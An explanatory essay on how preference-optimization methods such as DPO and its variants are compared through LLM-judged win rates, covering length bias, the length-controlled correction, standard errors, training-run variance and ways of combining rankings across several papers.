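# How preference-optimization methods are compared, and why the reported results are hard to trust

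## How a preference-optimization paper compares methods

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a chatbot. A language model that can already write fluent answers is trained further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has picked the better answer in each pair. This makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this since 2023, and a new proposal usually comes with a table in which it beats the older ones. The table most often reports a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another AI model, prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed opponent's. Whether a difference in win rate shows that one training method is better than another depends on choices the researchers make long before they report the results.

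### Preference data and DPO

The pairs come from people or from other AI models. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people supplied the comparisons in PRISM, a dataset designed to capture disagreement about values, while about 115 crowd workers produced Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data. Most popular datasets now use a strong model instead of people to rate other models' answers, as Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

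UltraFeedback was the first prominent dataset of this kind. It holds 63,967 prompts with four answers each from a pool of seventeen models, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO trains on pairs of answers, so the scores must first be turned into pairs, and different rules for doing this would produce different training sets from the same scores. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) pairs each answer that has an average score of five with an answer to the same prompt that scored at least two points lower.

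The older way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* that tends to be higher for the better answer in a pair. They then train the language model by trial and error to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models, multiplied by a number called β.

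Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, removes the reward model by a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the best model under the RLHF objective has a known form: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for *r* turns the reward into β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet. What is left goes into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The result is the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

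$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here *y_w* is the better answer to a prompt *x*, and *y_l* is the worse one. For any answer *y*, *d*(*y*) is the logarithm of the ratio just described, or log π_θ(*y* | *x*) minus log π_ref(*y* | *x*). π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

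A small β lets the model drift far from its starting point, and a large β holds it close. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one. The difference between the two logarithms is then log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.80, and further training on the pair changes the model little. With β = 0.1, the same shift gives only 0.53, and the ratio of the two changes would have to grow from 4 to about a million to reach 0.80. The best β depends on the model and the data, so researchers have to search for it.

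### Why so many variants followed

DPO made experiments easier to run because it needs less computing power than RLHF and much less code, and a variant can differ from it by a single line. It also has weaknesses that researchers can try to fix, and Lambert lists several. DPO gives every pair equal weight, however clear or doubtful the preference was. It rewards only a growing gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so both probabilities can fall as long as that of the worse answer falls faster. The answers in the training data come from earlier or other models, so the model may learn little about the text it would write itself.

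The best-known variants change different parts of the formula. IPO drops the assumption that every answer has a single underlying score, which would rule out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). KTO bases its loss function on a theory of human decisions in which people weigh gains and losses unequally. ORPO and SimPO remove the reference model, and SimPO also adjusts for answer length.

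*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent variant, HyPO (short for Hybrid-DPO), to address a problem with DPO on pairs where the reference model gives the worse answer a higher probability. Suppose β = 1 and the worse answer's log-probability is 3 higher than the better answer's under the reference model, but only 1 higher under the model in training. DPO counts this as a gain of 2 and cuts the pair's weight in training to 0.12, although the model still gives the worse answer a higher probability. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs, which keeps the weight at 0.73. About 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs were of this kind, even with a reference model already trained with SimPO.

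The argument is plausible, but so are the arguments for many other variants, and only an experiment can show whether the change produces better answers.

### One comparison from start to finish

Yuan and colleagues first chose four starting models, a "base" and an "instruct" version of both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They made the base versions by fine-tuning the raw models on about 200,000 example conversations, and used instruct versions that the developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The starting model had a large effect. When both were trained with DPO, the base Mistral model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.6% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, while the instruct Llama model had 40.9%, a gap of 18 points. Replacing DPO with HyPO added between 3.8 and 10.4 points on the same measure. Lambert holds that the algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.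 These numbers mostly fit that view, although the worst and best methods on the base Mistral model were 21 points apart.

The paper trains its models for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. For the instruct models, it uses a version of the dataset released by the SimPO team.

Yuan and colleagues considered the learning rate (the size of each training step) and β the most sensitive settings. For each method they trained themselves, they tried two values of each setting and kept the combination with the lowest loss on pairs held back from training. They also used some models that the SimPO developers had already trained and published.

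HyPO also got two additions at this stage. In the main comparison, its reference model was a model already trained with SimPO, whereas standard DPO uses the starting model. Its loss also included a fixed margin of 10, which demanded a wider gap between the better and the worse answer. The HyPO row therefore reflects three changes, only one of which is the idea in the paper's title. Yuan and colleagues checked how much the additions contribute. On the two Llama models, HyPO leads DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and removing both additions cuts that lead by 4.2 points. The check leaves out the natural counterpart, DPO with the same two additions. A cleaner test elsewhere in the paper compares plain HyPO and DPO directly on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, using the same starting model, reference model and settings. HyPO won 55.9% to 44.1%.

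The trained models then had to write answers, and for this Yuan and colleagues used two benchmarks with their default opponents and judge:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. One of them is "What are the best exercises for beginners?" The default opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, in its preview version of November 2023, and the default judge is the same model.
- Arena-Hard, in its version 0.1, has 500 harder prompts. The default opponent is an older GPT-4, version 0314, and the default judge is again GPT-4 Turbo.

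On AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one it wrote itself. The researcher chooses the sampling temperature, and that choice alone can change a win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.7 for the base Mistral model, 0.5 for the instruct Mistral model and 0.9 for both Llama models. They used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard.

The raw win rate is calculated from the judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, because AI judges tend to favour long answers and preference optimization tends to produce them. In one experiment by Tsai and colleagues, a Mistral model's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds of training. The length-controlled rate uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The gap between two methods can depend heavily on which rate is used. On the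 instruct Mistral model, HyPO leads SimPO by 7.9 points in raw win rate but by 0.5 points in length-controlled win rate.

The resulting table gives three win rates for each of nine methods on each of four starting models, 108 numbers in all. HyPO comes first in all twelve columns, usually beating the runner-up by 2.5 to 4.5 points. None of the numbers has an error margin, although the limited number of prompts alone makes a single win rate uncertain by a point or more. Yuan and colleagues' headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is the mean of twelve relative gains, one for each column.

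### Five papers, five set-ups

Other researchers make different choices at nearly every step. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, in which the model repeatedly generates several answers to each prompt, a stronger model rates them, and a DPO-style update follows. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, train on rankings of five answers instead of pairs. Imai and colleagues' MixDPO replaces the single β with a spread of values, on the grounds that some preferences are stronger than others. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, skip training. They generate many answers to each prompt (64 in the headline results) and use a preference model to select among them, but they measure success in the same way.

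| Paper | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Temperature of the answers | Reported error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 805 (AlpacaEval 2) and 500 (Arena-Hard) | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5 to 0.9; greedy on Arena-Hard | None |
| Tsai and colleagues | 805 | GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o | 0.001 | Standard error of at most 1.9 points (raw win rate) |
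| Haldar and colleagues | 805 | The untrained base model | GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | None (standard errors over five seeds for other measures) |
| Imai and colleagues | 425 per dataset | The SFT model | GPT-4 Turbo | Not stated | Significance tests (raw win rate only) |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 100 per dataset | The dataset's reference answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0 in one appendix experiment, otherwise not stated | None |

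These five papers are illustrations. They are not a representative sample, and nobody should infer from them how common each choice is.

Four of the five papers report results under the name AlpacaEval 2, but only Yuan and colleagues kept its prompts, opponent and judge. Imai and colleagues applied the procedure to prompts from their own test data. Tsai and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the opponent and the judge, and they warn that their numbers are not comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers. The papers also count wins differently. Hosseini and colleagues asked their judge about each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. They counted anything else as a draw, worth half a win.

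Scores clearly depend on the opponent. With the same judge and prompts, the best Llama model of Tsai and colleagues has a length-controlled win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o and 70.2% against the older GPT-4-0613. Haldar and colleagues report 94.8% for a Llama model with three billion parameters, but against a weak opponent, the same model before any training to follow instructions.

The choice of opponent can change which method ranks higher, as well as move all the scores up or down. In the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, a single round of Direct Nash Optimization has a higher length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO against GPT-4o (39.0% to 37.0%), but a lower one against GPT-4-0613 (61.4% to 66.4%). Both comparisons use the same two trained models.

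Results can also differ when the reported set-up is the same. In their abstract, Imai and colleagues report that one version of MixDPO gains 11.2 points over DPO on PRISM with a small model, Pythia-2.8B. DPO won 51.1% of the time against the SFT model, and MixDPO won 62.3%. Their significance tests support the difference. An appendix table lists the same dataset, model and version of MixDPO, but gives 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for MixDPO. The gain there is 5.3 points, mainly because DPO does better, and Imai and colleagues do not explain why.

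## What a win rate measures and how uncertain it is

Imai and colleagues report one method's gain over DPO as 11.2 points in one table and 5.3 in the other. Judging whether chance could explain the difference requires knowing how much a win rate varies when the training method stays the same, which follows from how the win rate is defined.

### An average over prompts, answers and judgments

A win rate averages over the prompts users might send, the answers each model might write, and the verdicts a judge might give. For a tested model *m* and an opponent *b*, it is

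$$W(m,b) = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim b}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the tested model's answer, *y′* is the opponent's, and the last term is the probability that the judge prefers *y*. No benchmark computes these averages exactly. AlpacaEval 2 estimates them from 805 prompts, normally with one answer from each model and one judgment per prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in the documentation of *AlpacaEval* that the software shuffles the order in which the judge sees the two answers, and gives each model half a win if the answers are identical.

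Some judgments may also be missing because the judge refuses or fails to give a readable verdict. A win rate computed from the rest describes only the prompts that received one. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), about 70% of the pairs from a psychotherapy dataset had no readable verdict.

A win rate measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. Suppose a careful reader grades answers to five prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and the opponent gets a 6 every time.

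| Model | Grades | Average grade | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 4.6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 10, 10 | 7.6 | 70% | 100% | 40% |

Model A beats the opponent on most prompts, although its answers are worse on average. Model B never loses, but its win rate ranges from 40% to 100% depending on how ties are counted, and under one of the three tie rules it ranks below Model A.

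The default judge of AlpacaEval 2 gives graded judgments. The software records the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict, so a model might get 0.8 instead of a full win. This number measures the judge's confidence rather than how much better the answer is, since a judge can be almost certain that one answer is slightly better. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both a graded win rate and a discrete one, which counts every judgment as a win or a loss. The two rates can differ widely. If the judge favoured a model with probability 0.55 on every prompt, the graded rate would be 55% and the discrete rate 100%.

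### The case for using a win rate at all

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a model that respects preference data. To produce such data, someone picks a distribution of prompts, two sources answer each prompt, and a label records which answer was better. The paper sets two conditions that an evaluation must meet to be faithful to this process.

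- *Preference-consistency* concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer. The score must then be an increasing function *h* of the probability that the model's answer is preferred.
- *Prevalence-consistency* concerns mixtures. If a model gives one kind of answer 30% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the one score plus 70% of the other. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opposing answers.

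Every model is a mixture of single answers, and every set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, so prevalence-consistency makes the score a weighted average over single cases. Preference-consistency makes the value of each case *h*(*p*), where *p* is the preference probability. When *h*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the ordinary win rate.

This is a good argument against some alternatives to the win rate. Researchers sometimes report how often a model assigns a higher probability to the better answer in a stored pair. This measure fails prevalence-consistency, because the model might almost never write either answer. Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate, so researchers cannot report the training loss in place of the win rate.

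The theorem does not specify *h*, however, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A wins with probability 0.60 on every prompt, while model B wins with probability 0.99 on half of them and 0.15 on the other half. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. If *h* is the logarithm of the odds, B scores higher, 1.43 to 0.41. This is a reasonable choice of *h*, because under the Bradley–Terry model the resulting score equals the average reward, up to a constant.

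Prevalence-consistency is also a strong condition. It rules out any score based on a model's worst answers, because such a score is not an average. It also rules out rewarding variety, since a model that always gives its best answer to a prompt scores at least as well as one that varies. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, therefore measured the diversity of answers separately. In their experiments, two other families of DPO variants traded diversity against win rate. Someone who cares about diversity or about rare but disastrous answers has reason to reject the condition, and with it the conclusion that only a win rate counts.

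Finally, the theorem is relative to a given judge and a given opponent. When the judge is GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate is faithful to the preferences of GPT-4 Turbo. (What the choice of opponent does to a ranking is a matter for the comparison of many methods.)

### The length-controlled win rate

The judge favors long answers, and a developer can exploit this with a one-sentence instruction. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and had the judge compare these answers with the model's normal ones. The raw win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one.

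To correct for this, their length-controlled rate starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The model term is a constant for the overall difference in quality. In the length term, ℓ is the length of an answer. Dividing by the standard deviation puts length differences on a common scale, and the tanh function flattens large ones, so making a very long answer even longer hardly counts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judgments depend on length. In the prompt term, γ is the difficulty of a prompt for the opponent, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for the model being evaluated.

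The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A joint regression over all models on the public leaderboard, more than 120 at the time, estimates γ for each of the 805 prompts.
2. With these values held fixed, a separate regression fits the remaining coefficients to the tested model's own judgments. The scores of older models therefore stay the same when a new one joins the leaderboard.
3. The software sets the length term to zero, computes the predicted preference on every prompt, and averages:

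$$W^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term for a prompt is −0.8, the prompt term is 0.1, φ is 0.6, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46, and the regression predicts a preference of 0.44. Without the length term it predicts 0.33, which is the value used in the average.

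The correction worked as intended for GPT-4 Turbo, whose win rate then varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. It also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

The length correction worked less well for weaker models. After it, GPT-4-0613 still scored 12.2 points higher with the detailed instruction than with the concise one, compared with 13.8 points before. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the range grew from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Dubois and colleagues report that sensitivity to the instructions fell from 25% to 10%, but this is a normalized standard deviation, and these models' win rates had risen a good deal. Papers compare methods in percentage points, and on that scale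 length instructions still made a difference.

Perhaps differences in length should affect the win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of an answer into a part that is independent of length, such as trustworthiness, and the amount of information, which grows with length. A model told to be concise may leave out something the user wanted. The regression that adjusts for length uses only the number of characters, so it treats useful detail and padding the same way.

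The length correction can also fail when one model's answers are nearly always longer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Without both, the win rate at equal length is an extrapolation. Tsai and colleagues' Mistral model, which gives very long answers, may be such a case. Its LC and raw win rates against GPT-4o were 18.4% and 18.5%, so either the judge did not reward the extra length or the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model term.

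The second explanation is plausible because the regression includes a safeguard against manipulation. Without it, a developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, a raw win rate of 3.7% became an LC win rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes what it can to the model term first. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

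The regression does not correct for other known biases, such as the judge's tendency to favor lists and answers that resemble its own. The label "LC" also does not always refer to this regression. *Towards Spec Learning* uses it for a simpler regression whose only terms are a constant and the difference in length.

### The standard error of a win rate

Let *v*ᵢ be the judgment on prompt *i*, a number between 0 and 1. The win rate, written here as a fraction *W*, is the mean of *n* such numbers. If the prompts are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of that mean is the standard deviation of the judgments divided by √*n*:

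$$\mathrm{SE}(W)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (v_i-W)^2}{n\,(n-1)}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}\quad\text{for yes-or-no judgments}$$

With 805 prompts and a win rate of 40%, the standard error is √(0.24/805), or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, 3.4 points, in each direction. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many prompts. The population being sampled is somewhat hypothetical, because AlpacaEval's prompts come from five existing datasets, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, may not represent real use.

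Graded judgments have smaller errors. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the variance of the judgments is at most *W*(1 − *W*), and it reaches that limit only if every judgment is 0 or 1. Published errors show the difference. Tsai and colleagues used an older AlpacaEval prompt that asks the judge for a plain ranking, and their printed error of 1.76 points at a win rate of 48.3% is exactly what the yes-or-no formula gives. *AlphaPO* (2025), a paper on another DPO variant, reports 1.40 points for a DPO model at 36.8%, where the formula would give 1.70. (Its table calls this number a standard deviation over prompts, but the standard deviation of the judgments themselves would be about 40 points.)

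A smaller standard error makes a comparison more sensitive only if the gaps between models shrink by less. Suppose one judge records 0.9 and 0.1 wherever another would record 1 and 0. All standard errors shrink by a fifth, but so do all gaps between models. Graded judgments help only if the judge's degree of confidence carries information, for instance if its scores are closer to 0.5 in the cases it gets wrong.

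### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Papers on preference optimization are mostly interested in the gap between two methods, and its error depends on how the judgments of the two models go together:

$$\mathrm{SE}(W_A-W_B)=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here ρ is the correlation, across prompts, between the judgments of the two models' answers. It is usually positive, because both models are less likely to win on a prompt where the opponent wrote an excellent answer. If each win rate has an error of 1.7 points, the gap between them has an error of 2.4 points when ρ = 0 and 1.7 points when ρ = 0.5.

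Readers who have the individual judgments don't need to guess ρ. They can make a paired comparison by subtracting one model's judgment from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of the mean of the 805 differences. A published table with only two win rates and their standard errors doesn't contain enough information to do this.

*SimPO* (2024) reports raw win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 40.5% when trained with SimPO and 37.9% when trained with DPO. With yes-or-no judgments, those rates would be 326 and 305 wins. The following table shows the 2.6-point gap in standard errors. The figures for graded judgments are based on a standard error of 1.4 points for each win rate, about the size that *AlphaPO* reports.

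| Type of judgment | Error of the gap, ρ = 0 | Gap in standard errors | Error of the gap, ρ = 0.5 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2.4 points | 1.1 | 1.7 points | 1.5 |
| Graded | 2.0 points | 1.3 | 1.4 points | 1.9 |

None of the four values reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The correlation would have to be about 0.7 for yes-or-no judgments to reach it, and a little under 0.6 for graded ones. A study would need roughly 2,800 prompts with yes-or-no judgments and ρ = 0.5, or 1,800 with graded ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

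So this gap is weak evidence that SimPO produced the better model. The same calculation gives stronger evidence for SimPO with the base Mistral model, where the paper reports raw win rates of 20.8% for SimPO and 12.5% for DPO, a gap of 4.5 standard errors even if the judgments are uncorrelated.

Li and colleagues ran paired tests on an early version of AlpacaEval and found that 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. Competing preference-optimization methods are often harder to separate because their win rates differ by only a few points, whereas the win rates on that leaderboard ranged from about 15% to GPT-4's 95%.

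The bootstrap is another way to estimate the uncertainty in the gap between two methods. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* resamples its judgments with replacement 10,000 times, recomputes the gap each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The main table averages the gaps from three benchmarks with equal weight, but the bootstrap pools all their prompts, so a benchmark with more prompts counts for more. The interval is therefore for a slightly different gap from the one in the table.

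### The error AlpacaEval prints for the LC win rate

SimPO's lead over DPO on the instruct Llama model is larger in LC win rate, 44.7% to 40.3%. Whether 4.4 points is a lot depends on the error of an LC win rate, and sources disagree about what AlpacaEval's reported LC error measures. In the evaluations of Tsai and colleagues, AlpacaEval reported an error of at most 0.26 points for the LC rate and up to 1.9 for the raw rate. They regard the LC figure as an error of the regression fit and do not use it to compare models. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) instead describes both errors as standard errors of the mean. AlpacaEval's documentation defines an error only for the raw rate, and Dubois and colleagues give no formula for an LC error in their paper.

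The size of the number supports Tsai and colleagues. If the regression contained only the model term, the LC rate would equal the raw rate and have the same sampling error, about 1.8 points for their best Llama model. The other terms, length and prompt difficulty, can reduce that error only as far as they predict the judgments. To reduce it to 0.26 points, they would have to explain about 98% of the variance in 805 yes-or-no verdicts, which they surely do not. Including them can even increase the error when length is hard to separate from quality.

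The software may get such a small number by dividing the spread of the predicted preferences across prompts by √805, but this is a guess. That calculation would treat the fitted coefficients as known exactly, although they come from the same 805 judgments. However the number is computed, a reader who took 0.26 as the sampling error would conclude that a one-point LC gap is reliable, when sampling noise could easily produce a gap that size.

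A proper standard error must also account for variation in the fitted regression. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this for a related quantity, how much a feature of an answer affects its chance of winning at a given difference in length. It recomputes the length variable, refits the regression and recomputes the effect in every bootstrap sample. To compare two models on AlpacaEval, one would resample the prompts, keeping both models' judgments on each prompt together, then refit both regressions and subtract one LC win rate from the other. Until someone does this for SimPO and DPO, the best guess is that the LC gap has roughly the same standard error as the raw gap. The LC gap of 4.4 points would then be about two to three standard errors.

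### Prompts, answers and training runs

All the errors so far concern two finished models. A paper on a training method wants to say something about the method, and would get a different number if it trained the model again. Chance enters a reported win rate through the prompts in the benchmark, the answers the model happened to generate, and the training run that produced the model. Roughly,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat W)\approx \sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{n}$$

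The error bar on a win rate is usually calculated from how much the judgments vary across prompts. It is normally described as the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is all it measures when decoding is greedy and the judge is consistent. When the model samples its answers, the variation also includes randomness from sampling, and one answer per prompt is not enough to tell how much.

Suppose a model wins with probability 0.7 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. Its win rate is 40%, and the total variance of 0.24 consists of 0.09 from differences between prompts and 0.15 from random variation in the answers. Sampling ten answers per prompt would reduce the error from 1.7 to 1.1 points. More answers would hardly help, because the variance between prompts would remain. If two models both had these probabilities and sampled their answers independently, the correlation between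 their judgments would be 0.09/0.24, or 0.38. The value of 0.5 used above may therefore be too high, which would overstate the benefit of pairing.

Evaluating on more prompts does not reduce the variance between training runs, and a single run gives no information about it. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once and say they do not know how much results vary between runs. They did run their full procedure on Llama a second time, in a somewhat different configuration, as the reference for their ablations. In that run, the LC win rate against GPT-4o was 43.9% instead of 45.3%, and the average answer was 5,324 characters long instead of 3,786. Two runs are not enough to tell whether chance or the changed configuration caused these differences, but they suggest that the second decimal place in these tables means little.

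Zhang and Ranganath give a reason to expect a method's results to vary between training runs. In their experiments with methods that optimize the win rate directly, the success of the optimization predicted performance better than the design choices that distinguish their objectives did. They recommend training such methods with several seeds.

Suppose repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If two methods are each trained once, the gap between them has an error of 2.1 points from training alone. Combining this with the paired error of 1.7 points from the prompts gives 2.7 points, slightly more than SimPO's raw lead over DPO on the instruct Llama model. *AlphaPO* reports that lead as 0.1 points (36.9% to 36.8%). The change could be due to different settings or to chance.

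The 7.6-point gap between Imai and colleagues' two figures for DPO seems harder to attribute to the prompts. With 425 prompts per rate, the difference between two independent evaluations of the same model would have a standard error of at most 3.4 points, and probably less if both used the same prompts. A gap of more than two standard errors can occur by chance, but a different training run or a change in the evaluation is a more likely explanation.

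## Comparing many methods at once

Chance in the prompts and training runs can move the gap between two methods by a few points, and most papers compare more than two. The main table of Yuan and colleagues has nine methods, which makes 36 pairs for each starting model. Most readers will look for the method at the top, but which method ranks first depends partly on which answers the judge saw side by side and partly on luck. The more methods a table includes, the more likely it is that at least one gets an impressive result by chance.

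### One opponent for every method

In the usual design, the judge compares each method's answers with those of the same baseline model, never with those of a competing method. Yuan and colleagues measured how often HyPO beats GPT-4 Turbo and how often DPO does. We can only infer from those two win rates that HyPO would beat DPO.

The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO applies to single answers, can make this inference explicit. Applied to whole models, it gives each model *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assumes

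$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P}=s_i-s_j$$

If two methods have faced the same opponent, subtracting the log-odds of one's win rate from the log-odds of the other's cancels the opponent's strength. The difference predicts how a direct match between the two methods would go.

The calculation also shows that equal gaps in percentage points can correspond to quite different head-to-head win rates. Haldar and colleagues judged every trained model against its own untrained base model. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, two versions of their method won 94.8% and 88.3% of the time. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the better of those versions won 55.3%, and an extension of DPO to rankings won 48.6%. Both gaps are just under 7 points. But under Bradley–Terry, the better method would win 71% of direct comparisons on the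 small model and only 57% on the large one.

The 94.8% and the 55.3% can't be compared, because the opponents were different models and no chain of comparisons connects them.

### Every method against every other

Having a judge compare two methods' answers directly measures how often one beats the other, which the usual design infers from each method's win rate against a shared baseline. Yuan and colleagues made direct comparisons for three models, including the plain HyPO model, which beat DPO 55.9% of the time. The paper also gives raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for what appear to be the same two models, 28.5% for HyPO and 21.9% for DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that HyPO should win 58.7% of direct comparisons, with a standard error of almost 3 points. That agrees with the measured result, although two closely related models are a lenient test of the indirect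 method.

Comparing every pair of *k* methods directly takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 matches, or 36 for nine methods and 190 for twenty. Researchers can reuse the same answers in every match, so only the amount of judging grows. Showing that a new method beats eight older ones takes only eight direct matches, one fewer than the nine win rates in the usual table.

### Several answers ranked together

A judge can also rank the answers of several models at once. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used this design to compare models they had trained with DPO on the PRISM data. The models differed in whose preferences counted. The "Hard Panel" model learned only from 145 raters chosen by lottery to match the US population. The "Soft Panel" model learned from all raters, with more weight on those who had a higher chance of selection. Judges read the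 answers of five models together, in random order, and ranked them against 75 principles that came from a representative panel of Americans.

What this measures is one order per prompt. An order of five answers implies ten pairwise results, but they all come from a single judgment, and an analysis that counted them as ten independent verdicts would make the error look too small. The overall order of the models is again an inference, and it depends on how one combines the rankings. Sana and colleagues used six methods:

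- The Borda count gives a model one point for every rival below it in a ranking.
- The Copeland method counts how many rivals a model beats on most prompts.
- The Kemeny–Young method looks for the overall order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results.
- Three probability models estimate strengths or a central order. Bradley–Terry uses the implied pairs. Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer and then the best of the rest. Mallows treats each ranking as a noisy copy of one true order.

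Copeland and Borda can pick different winners. Suppose the judge ranks A above B above C on three prompts, and B above C above A on two. A wins under Copeland because it beats both B and C by three prompts to two. But B wins under Borda, with seven points to A's six, because A comes last on the two prompts where it isn't first.

Sana and colleagues present their result as a rank order under each of the six methods. The Hard Panel model came first under all six, and the Soft Panel model always ranked above the model that learned from all raters equally, so the choice of method doesn't explain this order. But any bias in the judges' rankings would affect all six calculations, so their agreement is not six independent confirmations. A rank order also doesn't show how large the lead was. In the main experiments, the Hard Panel model learned from a single panel of 145 people drawn by lottery.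 A different draw might have produced a better or worse model, and collecting more rankings from the judges would not remove that uncertainty.

Joint ranking has its own biases. In preliminary experiments for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), AI judges ranked answers meant to show five levels of a quality such as humor. The answers were presented in random order, so the one shown first should have been ranked last about 20% of the time. For humor, Llama 70B ranked it last 39% of the time and Qwen 72B 67%. In tests that combined humor with persuasiveness, Qwen ranked it last only 4% and 11% of the time, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task. Randomizing the order spreads such a bias evenly over the models but adds noise.

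A fixed order of answers is worse. When Tsai and colleagues built their training data, GPT-4o scored six answers in one query, always with its own answer last, so nobody can separate a preference for that answer from an effect of its position.

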